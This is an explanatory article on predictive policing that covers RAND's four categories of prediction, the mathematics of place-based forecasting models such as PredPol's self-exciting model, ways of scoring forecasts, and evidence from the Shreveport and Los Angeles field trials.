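# What predictive policing predicts: crimes, offenders and victims

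## What does predictive policing try to predict?

Predictive policing is the use of statistical predictions to choose targets for police action, either to prevent crimes or to solve past ones. Some targets are places. A program picks out a few city blocks, and a patrol car spends part of the evening there. Other targets are people. A model may rate a parolee likely to reoffend, a map of break-ins may suggest where an unknown burglar lives, and a woman's answers to a short questionnaire may suggest that her partner could kill her.

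Each of these is an estimate of risk rather than a forecast that a particular crime will happen. The event may also have already happened. Statisticians use "prediction" for any estimate of something unknown from what is known, so ranking suspects for last week's robbery is a prediction too.

### Where the idea came from

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, credits the idea of predictive policing to the Los Angeles Police Department and its chief at the time, William Bratton. By 2008 Bratton was speaking widely about using data analysis to anticipate gang violence. He took the idea to two agencies of the US Department of Justice, the Bureau of Justice Assistance and the National Institute of Justice, which pays for research on crime and policing. The institute then held symposiums in Los Angeles in November 2009 and in Rhode Island in June 2010.

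Nobody at the National Institute of Justice's first symposium on predictive policing had a settled definition of the term. John Morgan, who ran the institute's science and technology office, proposed one that covered any police strategy or tactic using information and advanced analysis for "forward-thinking crime prevention", according to *Predictive Policing Symposiums*, the official record of both symposiums. That definition covers most of what a competent crime analyst was already doing, as some participants pointed out. Tom Casady, the police chief of Lincoln, Nebraska, thought that the label merely grouped existing strategies together and that only the vast amount of data was new.

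Casady made the point about one of the meeting's success stories, which Beth Pearsall retells in *Predictive Policing*, an article for the institute's journal. Police in Richmond, Virginia, had studied the random gunfire that broke out every New Year's Eve. On the last night of 2003, they posted officers at the times and places identified from the records. Gunfire fell by 47 per cent, weapons seizures rose by 246 per cent, and the department saved $15,000 in staff costs. "This is pretty basic stuff," Casady said. The results come from one night in one city, with no similar city for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop the analysis produced.

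The meeting also left unclear whether the new methods concerned people. Sean Malinowski, a Los Angeles police lieutenant, said that they identified only times and places, not specific individuals, and that officers would still need probable cause to arrest anyone. But the National Institute of Justice also recorded a presentation by his colleague Justin Eisenberg on a project to analyse the social networks of gangs in order to take the main players off the street. In a smaller session, participants asked whether they were looking at individuals, and advised one another to "tread carefully" if so.

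The institute gave planning grants to seven police agencies and gave RAND the job of supporting and evaluating their projects. In 2011, two of the seven received money for a second phase. Chicago got $1.5 million for work on gang conflicts, and Shreveport, Louisiana, got about $516,000 for a project on crimes such as robbery and burglary. The Shreveport project became a field trial of forecasts of where crimes would occur.

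Police in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz used a program called PredPol to forecast where crime would occur. RAND complains that much of the press coverage implied, or plainly stated, that the software could foresee crimes. Reports often cited the arrest of two suspects in a parking garage, but the program had sent officers there because thieves had recently broken into cars in the garage. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June.

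### The RAND report and its four categories

*Predictive Policing* (Perry, McInnis, Price, Smith and Hollywood, 2013) came out of this period and still supplies the field's basic vocabulary. It is a 189-page guide for police departments that were thinking of adopting the methods, and the National Institute of Justice paid for the work. According to Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief*, the guide was needed because the methods were already in wide use and departments had no comprehensive resource to help them choose among the tools.

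The team read academic papers, sales presentations and conference talks, along with military research on insurgents and roadside bombs. They also studied departments that were using promising techniques and interviewed members of eight law enforcement agencies. They ran no controlled trial for the guide, and few others had completed one. In the guide, RAND repeats several departments' accounts of their own success and warns that no one had independently verified them.

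The team had close ties to its subject. The agency that funded the guide was promoting predictive policing, RAND was evaluating that agency's demonstration projects, and Smith was president of the International Association of Crime Analysts. The team is still often sceptical, especially about vendors, but its guide is about how to do predictive policing well and only briefly discusses whether to do it.

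Perry and colleagues define predictive policing more broadly than Morgan does, including solving past crimes as well as preventing new ones. They divide the methods into four categories according to what they predict.

Methods for predicting crimes estimate where and when the risk of crime is higher. RAND illustrates this with a map of Washington, D.C., divided into 250-metre squares, with colours marking those that had the most robberies over six months. A place forecast like this covers an area and a period and does not identify individuals.

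Methods for predicting offenders estimate who will commit a crime. The criminologist Richard Berk, for instance, built a model of the risk that a person on parole or probation will commit homicide. The most important factor was the person's age at their first serious offence. Police can rank people by estimated risk to produce a list of potential offenders.

Methods for predicting perpetrators' identities try to identify suspects in crimes that have already happened. In one Vancouver case, a gang member had been shot, and the only clue was a partial description of the attackers' car. Police searched their intelligence files for the victim's known enemies and the vehicle registry for matching cars to narrow the list of suspects.

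Methods for predicting victims estimate who is likely to suffer harm. In Maryland, for example, officers at a domestic violence call assess the apparent victim's risk by asking her questions, such as whether her partner has ever threatened to kill her or has used a weapon against her. Depending on the answers, they may phone a counsellor on the spot.

People often speak of three aims instead of four categories: forecasting crimes, identifying offenders and identifying victims. They count three because "identifying offenders" covers both the person who may commit a crime in the future and the person who committed a past one. These are different problems, because a detective investigating a robbery knows that somebody committed it, while an analyst drawing up an offender list doesn't know whether there will be any crime at all.

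A two-way division has since become common. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a June 2024 workshop, sorts the strategies into place-based and person-based. This is useful for many purposes, but it puts the parolee, the robbery suspect and the threatened woman in the same category.

Even RAND's four categories overlap. Its table of methods for predicting offenders includes domestic violence cases with a high risk of injury or death, while its table for victims includes people at risk of domestic violence. The same history of police calls to a household can yield both predictions. Similarly, RAND notes that a method for identifying groups, such as gangs, that are about to attack each other also identifies those likely to be attacked, and it suggests searching crime databases for repeat offenders as one way to find potential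 victims. The calculation alone may therefore not settle whether police have predicted an offender or a victim. Often that depends on whether police or other services then watch the person or offer them protection.

### Old methods and new ones

For each category, RAND pairs conventional crime analysis with what it calls predictive analytics and finds that the newer methods nearly always extend or automate older ones.

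| What police want to know | Conventional analysis | Predictive analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when crime will happen | An analyst maps past crimes and judges by eye where they cluster | A statistical model estimates the risk in each area |
| Who will offend | An assessor adds up risk factors to reach a score | A model turns the same factors into a percentage chance |
| Who committed a past crime | An investigator reads intelligence reports and traces links by hand | Software matches clues to people across large databases |
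| Who will suffer harm | An officer reviews reports of domestic disturbances | Software searches several databases, including for incidents in other jurisdictions |

The choice between conventional methods and predictive analytics depends on the amount of data. RAND calls a data set large if it holds more than one analyst could remember without a computer, and small or moderate if an analyst could recall its key facts. Conventional methods cost little and can work quite well on small and moderate sets. Predictive analytics suits big departments with more records than anyone could read.

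Police can draw up an offender list with pencil and paper, so if such lists are unfair to the people on them, the unfairness didn't begin with software. Software increases the scale of the lists and makes them look more objective than a sergeant's hunch.

### Why anyone would expect crime to be predictable

Crime is predictable only statistically, as when an insurer predicts car accidents without knowing who will crash. RAND thinks so mainly because criminals tend to repeat the kind of crime that has worked for them before, near the same place and around the same time. They do this often enough for the methods to work reasonably well.

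RAND explains the habit with a "blended theory" that combines several criminological theories. In this theory, offenders and victims follow regular patterns of life, and crime is more likely where those patterns overlap. Geography and time of day shape the patterns. As offenders move about, they make more or less rational choices based on the area, the target and the chance of getting caught.

For example, a man might walk from his flat to a bus stop every weekday morning, past a row of houses that stand empty from nine to five. He notices an unlocked side gate, steals a laptop one Tuesday, and isn't caught. The theory leads us to expect the next burglary on or near the same route, on a weekday, in a similar house. It also gives police a way to respond. If they start to patrol the street, or the owner locks the gate, he will weigh the risk and effort against the reward differently.

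RAND says that the theory best fits offences between strangers, such as robbery, burglary and theft. It says the theory fits vice and relationship violence less well because they grow out of connections between people that extend beyond any small area, and because they involve decisions that the usual model of a criminal weighing risks and rewards doesn't capture. A man who beats his wife, for example, hasn't chosen her because she lives on his way to work, and moving to another neighbourhood won't necessarily protect her. For such cases, researchers have therefore used other theories to develop instruments like the Maryland questionnaire.

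So the theory used to justify predictive policing in general mostly justifies place forecasts. According to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, also told the 2024 workshop that place-based prediction grew out of environmental criminology, which holds that surroundings shape where crime concentrates. Early promoters of place-based prediction presented it as objective and efficient, and particularly as a way to deal with racial bias. Prediction about people has less support, and RAND calls those methods "much less mature".

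### From prediction to police work

RAND stresses above all that a forecast prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, and it describes prediction as one part of a four-step cycle.

The first step is data collection. Police gather records of crimes, incidents and offenders, and may add outside information, for example on businesses or the local population. Combining these sources is difficult, and RAND found little evidence that departments had formal rules for doing it. The second step is analysis, which turns the records into predictions. The third is police operations, in which officers intervene. The last is the criminal response. Police arrest some offenders, while others give up, move elsewhere or change their methods. By then the original data are out of date, and the cycle starts again.

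The interventions come in three levels. A generic intervention adds more of the usual resources, such as extra officers in a hot spot (a small area where recorded crime is concentrated) or extra meetings with a parole officer for a person rated high risk. A crime-specific intervention fits the resources to the type of crime police expect. A problem-specific intervention addresses the cause of the risk. For a place, that could mean better street lighting or new locks. For a person, it could mean pressure from police and community groups, combined with social services for those who want to change. RAND hypothesizes that the more elaborate interventions cost more and achieve more.

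### Four words for talking about mistakes

Predictions about risk will sometimes be wrong. An error is a false positive if a person or place is flagged as high risk but the predicted event does not happen, and a false negative if they are rated low risk but the event does happen. Precision is the share of flagged people or places for which the event happens. The base rate is how common the event is in the whole population.

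In an invented example, a state has 10,000 people on parole, and 100 of them will go on to kill someone, so the base rate is 1 per cent. A model flags 500 parolees as high risk, and 40 of them later kill, so its precision is 8 per cent. The other 460 are false positives. The remaining 60 killers are false negatives, among the 9,500 parolees the model rated low risk. The model does well in one way, since a flagged parolee is eight times as likely to kill as one picked at random, but 92 per cent of the people it flags will kill nobody. This result is common when predicting rare events, because harmless people so heavily outnumber dangerous ones.

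RAND reports that Berk's homicide model can identify "only about eight future killers out of 100". If that means that eight of every 100 people flagged go on to kill, the figure is the model's precision. If it means that the model flags eight of every 100 future killers, it misses the other 92, and its precision is unknown. RAND took the number from a magazine article and gives no base rate, so either reading is possible.

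Whether a false positive or a missed case is worse depends on the aim of the prediction. A false positive on a map may waste an hour of patrol time and lead officers to question people on the street. A false positive on an offender list can put someone under surveillance who was never going to hurt anyone. In victim assessments, missing a warning is usually the greater concern because it can result in a death, while an unneeded call to a counsellor does little harm.

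### Myths and pitfalls

The fifth chapter of RAND's guide describes four myths about predictive policing. One is that the computer knows the future, when it only extrapolates from the past. Another is that it does everything, when people must still find and clean the data, discard absurd results such as hot spots in the middle of a river, and decide what to do. A third is that police departments need an expensive model, when most do not. RAND used six months of records to forecast crime in Washington for November 2009, and compared a regression, which weighs several factors at once, with a simple hot spot map. The regression was noticeably but not greatly better for vehicle thefts, and the two methods performed almost equally well for other thefts. The last myth is that accurate predictions automatically lead to large falls in crime.

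RAND also describes five pitfalls. One is to chase accuracy at the expense of usefulness. RAND shows a map that probably captures more than 99 per cent of Washington's robberies, but it flags over two-thirds of the city, so an officer learns nothing from it. Another pitfall is to accept a prediction without understanding the factors behind it. Departments also neglect evaluation, and very few of the practitioners RAND interviewed had checked whether their predictions or interventions worked. If crime falls after a city buys a vendor's software, the vendor may take credit for a decline that had already begun.

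Poor data is another pitfall, though the chapter's account of it is incomplete. It describes three defects. Records may be missing. Other police forces take the robbery reports for the National Mall, so the city's own map shows no risk there. Recorded times may be skewed. A spike in burglaries between seven and eight in the morning may only reflect when owners arrive and discover the night's break-ins. Finally, old records may be irrelevant to a new spree by a single offender.

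All of these are faults in how reports of crime reach the file. The chapter doesn't discuss the possibility that police look harder for crime in some neighbourhoods than in others and so record more of it there. It warns that biased inputs will skew the predictions, but its example is software with no record that a prolific burglar is already in custody. It comes closest when it notes that crime records correlate strongly with where officers spend their time, but it explains this only by officers turning up after crimes occur. Crimes could also enter the records because officers are already there. That would create a feedback loop in which predictions direct police, police record crime where they go, and those records shape the next predictions. The omission may matter little for burglary, which victims usually report, but it could matter a lot for drug offences, which police mostly discover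 themselves.

### The claim about places and people

The remaining pitfall is overlooking civil and privacy rights. RAND says that labelling either areas or people as worthy of police attention inherently raises concerns about these rights. But labelling areas "appears to pose fewer problems", because police are not directly targeting individuals. RAND adds that the data behind a hot spot don't typically identify anyone.

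RAND is much less comfortable with predictions about people. It asks what police should do with a prediction that a parolee will reoffend if the prediction is better than chance but far from certain. It reports that the usual answer is that most high-risk individuals are already under supervision or have at least been convicted of a felony, so police have almost complete freedom to take reasonable precautions. RAND admits that nobody has worked out which precautions are reasonable.

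That answer also covers only some cases. RAND's guide describes research used in Chicago, which found that a person once arrested alongside a future homicide victim may be orders of magnitude more likely to be killed. Because an arrest is not a conviction, someone could score high on such a measure without being on parole or having any felony record, and the argument from supervision would not apply to them.

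RAND supports its claim about places, which it hedges with "appears", with an argument rather than evidence. The claim is appealing because a map, unlike a list of people, names nobody. But the argument depends on the label applying only to the place, and RAND itself mentions two ways in which it may also apply to people. A hot spot drawn around a single address points to whoever owns the building or lives there. And the US Supreme Court has relaxed the standard of reasonable suspicion, the specific facts that an officer needs before briefly stopping someone, in "high-crime areas", a term whose formal meaning RAND calls an open question. If a forecast can help to make a street a high-crime area, it affects everyone who walks down it.

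## How does software forecast where and when crime will happen?

Place-based forecasting software ranks small areas of a city by their estimated risk of crime over the next shift, week or month, and flags those with the highest risk. The simplest methods use only the locations of past crimes. More complex ones also use how recent those crimes were, what is nearby, or dozens of other facts about each area.

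### Counting crimes and smoothing the count

An analyst can make a basic forecast by laying a grid over a map, counting the past crimes in each square and assuming that the squares with the highest counts will stay highest. RAND used Excel to make such a map of robberies in Washington. Many of its hot spots are isolated, and RAND could not tell which of them reflected a lasting risk and which reflected only chance over six months.

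The position of the grid lines also matters. If four robberies happen around the point where four squares meet, each square may get one robbery and none will stand out. Shifting the grid by half a square would put all four robberies in one square and make it a hot spot. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. It also affects maps based on police beats or census districts, where a large district may look dangerous only because it is large.

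Kernel density estimation reduces the problem by spreading each crime over the ground around it. Picture a small hill of risk on top of every recorded crime, highest at the spot itself and sloping away with distance. Where hills overlap, their heights add up:

risk at a point = Σ K(dᵢ / h)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the point to past crime i, and Σ means adding up over all past crimes. K is the kernel, the function that gives the hill its shape, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the hill's width. Widening the bandwidth merges many sharp peaks into a few broad ones. There is no general rule for choosing the bandwidth.

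Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, tested which kind of map best predicts where crime will happen. They took two years of police records from Camden and Islington in London, drew maps from the crimes before a chosen date, and checked where later crimes fell. Kernel density maps consistently did better than grid squares, census areas and ellipses drawn around clusters. Street robbery and theft from the person were easier to predict than burglary or vehicle crime.

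A density map shows where there are many crimes, which may not be where a person is most at risk. RAND describes a study of assaults in Cologne, most of which happened in the inner city. The researchers adjusted for the number of people in each area, using arrivals and departures at 550 public transport stations. After this adjustment, the risk was much higher in several outlying areas with many disadvantaged residents. The density map would suit a police commander who wants patrols near as many assaults as possible, while the adjusted map would be more useful to someone deciding where to walk.

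Forecasting when crime will happen can be just as simple, using hours of the week instead of squares on a map. In Washington, weekday robberies were concentrated between 8 p.m. and midnight, and weekend robberies between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. An analyst can also draw a separate map for each shift, though each map is then based on fewer crimes. *(Looking) Back to the Future*, a study of street crime, found that adding the time of day improved forecasts for particular shifts, and that the improvement depended mainly on how tightly the crimes clustered.

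### Near repeats

After one burglary, another often follows at the same house or close by. According to a study that RAND cites, a home in Beenleigh, Australia, had a 7 per cent chance of suffering a single burglary, but a home that had already suffered one had a more than 16 per cent chance of suffering another.

A house may be burgled again because the burglar now knows the way in and what is left to steal. Or it may have been an easy target all along, in which case the first burglary revealed the risk without adding to it. The Beenleigh figures fit both explanations, but which one is right affects what police should do. Patrols over the next few days make sense if the burglar is likely to return, whereas a house with a weak back door needs a better lock.

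Near-repeat methods assume that risk rises for a while after a crime. The British researchers Kate Bowers, Shane Johnson and Ken Pease devised a simple version for burglary. To score a cell, a computer looks at every burglary within 400 metres over the past two months and adds up

1 / ((1 + t)(1 + d))

where t is the number of weeks since the burglary and d is its distance in half-widths of a cell. A burglary in the cell today adds 1 to the score. One that happened three weeks ago, a full cell away, adds only 1/12.

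Precobs, a German program that police in Zurich and Bavaria adopted in the 2010s, is more selective, and on most days it makes no forecast for most of a city. It looks for burglaries that seem professional, based on details such as the method of entry and the goods taken. If one occurs in an area where near repeats have been common, the program proposes an alert for the surrounding streets over the following days, and a police analyst decides whether to issue it.

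### What stands nearby

Risk terrain modelling, which Joel Caplan and his colleagues at Rutgers University developed, forecasts crime from the features of a place. The analyst lays a grid over the city and tests which features, such as bars, bus stops or liquor stores, tend to occur in the same cells as a given crime. The program then counts how many of the selected features each cell contains. A more statistical version measures distances. If many robberies happen about 50 metres from a bar, the program gives a higher risk score to every point about that far from any bar in the city.

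Software that compares the features of places can flag a street with no recorded crime because it resembles streets with a lot of crime. Caplan and his colleagues tested this method on shootings in Irvington, New Jersey, and found that it predicted the next six months of shootings better than a map of the previous six months' shootings did. RAND warns, however, that a feature may only stand in for something simpler. If robberies cluster around subway stations, the reason may simply be that robbers go where there are people.

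Some of the features also describe people. The Irvington model used the homes of known gang members and the locations of drug arrests, and a similar map in Shreveport included the presence of people on probation or parole. This weakens RAND's reassurance that hot spot data don't typically identify anyone, because a block can be marked as high risk partly because of who lives there, even though the finished map names nobody.

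### Regression and machine learning

In RAND's example of a regression, the predicted number of robberies in an area next month is half of last month's robberies, plus a quarter of last month's calls about disorderly conduct, plus a constant. The computer chooses the weights that would have given the smallest squared errors on past data.

For its Washington map, RAND used the history of robberies and five other serious crimes in each cell and its eight neighbours, along with calls about disorder and suspicious activity. The map was less speckled than one based on the simple count, and the main shopping and entertainment districts stood out more clearly. But the smoothing could also remove isolated hot spots where the risk was probably real, such as subway stations with heavy foot traffic.

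Machine learning models can capture more complicated relationships. A decision tree might rate a cell high risk if it had a robbery last month, medium risk if it had none but more than five disorder calls, and low risk otherwise. A random forest builds many such trees from random portions of the data and uses the most common rating. With enough variables, a model can fit chance patterns in the past data, so analysts hold back some of the data and test the model on that. The more elaborate models also make it hard for an officer to find out why a cell is on the list.

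The Dutch Crime Anticipation System, which Amsterdam's police developed and the national force began to roll out in 2017, is a system of this kind. Its original version divided the city into squares 125 metres wide. For each square, it combined the crime history with census-type statistics and distances, such as those to the nearest motorway exit and to the homes of known suspects. A neural network, a model with many adjustable weights, used these data to estimate the risk for the next two weeks. The system then coloured the 3 per cent of squares with the highest estimated risk on a map.

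American vendors also began using more kinds of data. HunchLab combined past crimes with the weather, the calendar and nearby features. It also let police give more weight to serious crimes, so that a likely robbery could outrank several likely thefts. This weighting reflects a judgement about what police should prioritise and doesn't make the forecast more accurate. The gunshot-detection company ShotSpotter bought HunchLab in 2018 and later turned it into a product called ResourceRouter.

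### The model behind PredPol

PredPol used far less information, only the type, time and place of past crimes. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, but its founders had published the mathematics behind its forecasts in unusual detail.

One method of forecasting crime is adapted from earthquake research. Seismologists describe aftershocks with "self-exciting" models, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Mohler, Short and colleagues fitted one of these models to burglary in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011). They plotted the time between burglaries less than 200 metres apart in the San Fernando Valley of Los Angeles and found that short gaps were far more common than long ones, much as they are between an earthquake and its aftershocks.

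Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the simpler version that they tested with police. They divide the city into cells 150 metres wide and calculate for each cell

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum covers every past crime in that cell. The values in the table are invented, but they show how the formula behaves.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
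|---|---|---|
| λ(t) | Expected rate of crime in the cell at time t | The result |
| μ | Background rate, which differs from cell to cell | 0.003 crimes a day |
| tᵢ | The time at which past crime i happened | Today |
| θ | Average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers | 0.2 |
| ω | How fast the added risk fades | 0.1 a day, so the average delay is 10 days |

On an ordinary day this cell has a rate of 0.003, or one background crime in about 333 days. A burglary today adds θω, which is 0.02, and raises the rate to 0.023, almost eight times the background. The exponential term then shrinks the addition, so the rate falls to about 0.013 after a week and about 0.004 after a month, close to the background rate. If θ were 1 or more, each crime would trigger at least one other on average and the chain could continue forever, so θ must be below 1 for outbreaks to die out by themselves.

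Nobody can observe μ, θ or ω directly, because a police report doesn't say whether a burglary was an aftershock. The team therefore uses a method called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. It begins with guesses for the three values and uses them to work out, for each crime j, the probability that an earlier crime i triggered it:

pᵢⱼ = θω exp(−ω(tⱼ − tᵢ)) / λ(tⱼ)

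The probability that crime j was a background event is μ / λ(tⱼ). With the invented values, a burglary a week after the only previous one in its cell has a 77 per cent chance of being an aftershock, which falls to 25 per cent after a month.

The computer then improves the guesses by treating these probabilities as fractions of crimes. The new θ is the sum of the aftershock probabilities divided by the number of crimes. The new ω is 1 divided by the average delay between a crime and its aftershocks, with each pair weighted by its probability. The new μ for a cell is its expected number of background crimes divided by the number of days observed. The computer recalculates the probabilities with these values and repeats the cycle until the numbers stop changing.

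In the trials, the software did this at four every morning, using records from the latest 365 days. It then ranked the cells by λ and mapped the top 20 for each shift. It did not correct the records for any bias in where police had looked for crime. The model also did not account for patrols, so it could not distinguish a cell where patrols had kept crime low from one where crime would have been low anyway.

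The 2011 model let risk spread to neighbouring streets and let the background rate change over time. The 2015 formula is simpler and counts only crimes in the same cell, so a burglary just across the boundary does not raise the cell's predicted risk. In the 2011 study, the fitted model classed only about 13 per cent of 5,376 burglaries as aftershocks of an earlier burglary, and about 63 per cent of those were at the same house.

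Even that split is uncertain. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017), which adds features of places to this kind of model, uses simulations to show that the model becomes hard to interpret when some causes of crime are unmeasured. For instance, if a block of flats has a broken front door for two months, the burglaries there may look like a chain of aftershocks even though none of them triggered another.

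### How to score a forecast

The obvious way to score a forecast is to measure the share of later crimes that fall in the flagged area. But an analyst can raise that share by flagging more of the city, as in RAND's map that covered 99 per cent of Washington's robberies. Another map in RAND's guide, made with a commercial risk terrain tool, covered every purse snatching over the following two months because the analyst had deliberately coloured in most of the populated area. RAND advises accepting a lower share in return for hot spots small enough to patrol.

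Chainey and colleagues proposed the prediction accuracy index to take the area into account. It is the share of crimes captured divided by the share of the area flagged:

index = (n / N) / (a / A)

Here n is the number of crimes in the flagged area, N the number in the whole city, a the size of the flagged area and A the size of the city. Flagging places at random gives an index of about 1. RAND's 99 per cent map, which flagged over two-thirds of Washington, has an index of less than 1.5.

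Suppose a city of 100 square kilometres has 1,000 burglaries a year, and 2 square kilometres of flagged cells contain 120 of them. The forecast captures 12 per cent of the burglaries in 2 per cent of the area, so its index is 6. Burglary is six times as common per square kilometre in the flagged cells as in the city overall, so the forecast is clearly better than chance.

An officer sent to one of those cells is unlikely to encounter a burglary on any given day. If each cell is 150 metres wide, there are about 89 of them, and 120 burglaries a year come to about 1.35 per cell. The chance of a burglary in a flagged cell on a given day is therefore below 0.4 per cent. All 89 cells together have about one burglary every three days, so on most days every flagged cell is a false positive. Meanwhile, more than two burglaries a day happen in the rest of the city. The forecast is still six times better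 than chance, because a burglary is even less likely in an average cell.

The Los Angeles trial gave similar results. In the Southwest Division, Mohler and colleagues scored the model over 117 days when officers were not using its maps, so patrols guided by the forecasts could not affect the result. The flagged cells contained 46 of the 986 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, for an index of 3.5. The software flagged 20 cells for each of two daily shifts, which works out to about one crime per hundred flags.

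An analyst can inflate the index by flagging very little. In the invented city, a single cell with five burglaries a year would score 22, though flagging it alone would miss the other 995. The index also depends on where the city limits are. If the city annexed 100 square kilometres of empty farmland, the original forecast's score would rise to 12 without capturing any more burglaries. This helps explain why the model scored 85 in Maidstone, an English police division more than eleven times the size of Southwest, although it captured only about twice the share of crime that it did in Southwest. The index is useful for comparing methods in the same place but much less useful for comparing cities.

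### Whether complexity pays

Mohler and colleagues made that kind of comparison in three police divisions. Each day, the model and a professional crime analyst chose the same number of cells. The team later checked how well simple maps of the previous three or seven days' crimes would have done. The table gives the percentage of crimes that fell in each method's cells.

| Method | Southwest, Los Angeles | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent |
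|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exciting model | 4.7 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| Crime analyst | 2.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Seven-day map | 2.9 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Three-day map | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The model did better everywhere, and it saved the analysts between an hour and a half and four hours of work a day. But two of the paper's seven authors had founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board. The simple maps were also a weak comparison, because they used at most a week of crimes while the model used a year. A plain count of the past year's crimes in each cell would have been a fairer test, but the paper doesn't report how that would have done.

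A long-term count of past crimes would probably have done well. In Southwest, 97 per cent of the cells that the model flagged one day were flagged again the next day, and 62 per cent were still flagged a month later. A forecast that changes so little must depend mostly on the background rate, which is close to a count of past crimes. Much of the model's advantage may therefore have come from using a longer crime history rather than from modelling aftershocks.

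The 2011 study supports the same conclusion. When each method flagged a tenth of the area, the self-exciting model's flagged areas contained 660 of the 2,627 burglaries (25 per cent) and the near-repeat map's contained 547 (21 per cent). That map used data from the previous eight weeks. The best settings the team found for it used 39 weeks, which made it more like an ordinary map of long-term hot spots. The self-exciting model still did better, but by less at some sizes of flagged area.

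RAND also cites a study of burglary in Charlottesville, Virginia, in which models that combined crime history with geographic and census data did significantly better than a hot spot map. But in RAND's own experience, moving from fairly simple algorithms to the most sophisticated ones brought only marginal gains. Its test on thefts in Washington suggests why, since the regression and the hot spot map both came very close to a perfect forecast, which would pick the cells that turned out to have the most thefts. Thefts kept happening in the same places, so a better model could have added almost nothing.

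## Do patrols sent by forecasts reduce crime?

An accurate forecast does not prevent crime by itself. Researchers can measure accuracy by checking where later crimes occurred, but to measure prevention, they must compare crime under the forecast-based patrols with what would have happened otherwise. They could compare it with crime under no extra patrols, but to test the software, they need to compare it with crime under the same patrols sent by an ordinary crime map.

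Prevention also makes accuracy harder to measure. If patrols deter crime in the flagged cells, a correct forecast can look wrong. Researchers therefore prefer to score forecasts that no officer has acted on.

### What ordinary hot-spot patrols achieve

Patrols at ordinary hot spots have reduced crime in many studies. Mohler and colleagues describe an experiment in Philadelphia. Researchers ranked 120 hot spots by the number of crimes there over the previous three years and randomly chose half for foot patrols. Newly trained officers walked these areas for 16 hours a day, five days a week. The patrolled areas had 23 per cent fewer crimes than the others.

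Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, cite a review in which 80 per cent of police interventions at hot spots brought noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) draws together 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places. Most of the measures worked, with modest to moderate effects, and they pushed little crime into nearby areas. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) cites a review which found that neighbouring streets benefit at least as often as they suffer, but it also cites a study that tracked officers by GPS and found no fall in crime to match the increases in patrolling.

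*Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) describes a large hot-spot trial in Medellín, Colombia. Researchers identified 967 hot spots among 37,055 street segments and randomly assigned 384 of the hot spots to extra patrols for six months. Patrol time there rose from roughly an hour a day to at least 105 minutes. The field trials of forecasting software compared far fewer places, which made modest effects hard to detect.

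### Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested forecasts against ordinary crime maps. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated the trial for RAND in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014).

The trial ran from June to December 2012 in six police districts, matched by their crime levels. Three were randomly assigned to use forecasts. The department's own analysts built a regression model that estimated the risk of property crime over the next month in cells 400 feet wide. Their maps showed a cell in orange if the chance of at least one crime was between 40 and 60 per cent, and in red if it was higher. The other three districts used maps of recent crimes. Both groups could pay officers overtime for special operations against property crime.

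Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 offences per district where police used forecasts and by about 24 where they used ordinary maps. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or substantial harm. RAND calculated that the trial could have reliably detected an effect only if crime in the forecast districts had fallen by about 30 per cent.

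The forecast districts also used different tactics. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics, but the meetings never took place. Two of the districts shared a command, which sent out pairs of officers who did not have to answer routine calls. These officers looked for people with serious criminal records and questioned neighbours after a burglary or theft. In the third district, officers patrolled alone, answered calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Total overtime across the three districts dropped from 1,316 hours in July to 410 in September, as officers fell ill, took leave or lost interest.

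The null result therefore shows only that this programme, as the police carried it out, had no detectable advantage over the usual operations, not that patrols sent by forecasts fail. Because tactics and effort varied along with the maps, even a clear fall in crime would have been hard to attribute to the forecasts.

In the two districts with the shared command, property crime fell by a statistically significant 35 per cent relative to their matched districts during the first four months. This is weak evidence that the programme worked while the effort lasted, because the researchers picked out that period after seeing how the trial had gone, and crime in the two groups had diverged as much at other times in the previous five years. Much of the improvement also came in September, when overtime had already collapsed.

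The officers doubted that the forecasts added much. The flagged cells hardly changed from month to month, and RAND's observers heard officers say they already knew where the hot spots were. The officers valued the extra time to talk to residents more than the maps.

### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues tested only the accuracy of the PredPol model in Kent, and no patrol used the forecasts. The evidence on crime reduction comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles police and covers a total of 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013.

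Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received a map of boxes flagged by the model or chosen by the crime analyst. The maps looked the same either way, and the officers did not know there were two sources. They were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time and to decide for themselves what to do there.

Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the model's forecasts reduced crime by 7.4 per cent. Five of the seven authors had ties to PredPol, which stood to gain from a good result, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trials. The method behind the figure also has weaknesses.

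The figure does not come from comparing crime on the model's days with crime on the analyst's days. The team instead fitted this equation to each kind of day:

daily crimes in a division = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

Here μ is the division's expected number of crimes with no patrol in the boxes, and β is the change in crime for each extra minute of patrol. On days when the model chose the boxes, 1,000 more minutes of patrol were associated with 0.98 fewer crimes (standard error 0.43). On days when the analyst chose them, the same increase was associated with 0.47 fewer crimes (standard error 0.51). At average patrol levels, the model's β implies 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have about 58, which is the 7.4 per cent reduction.

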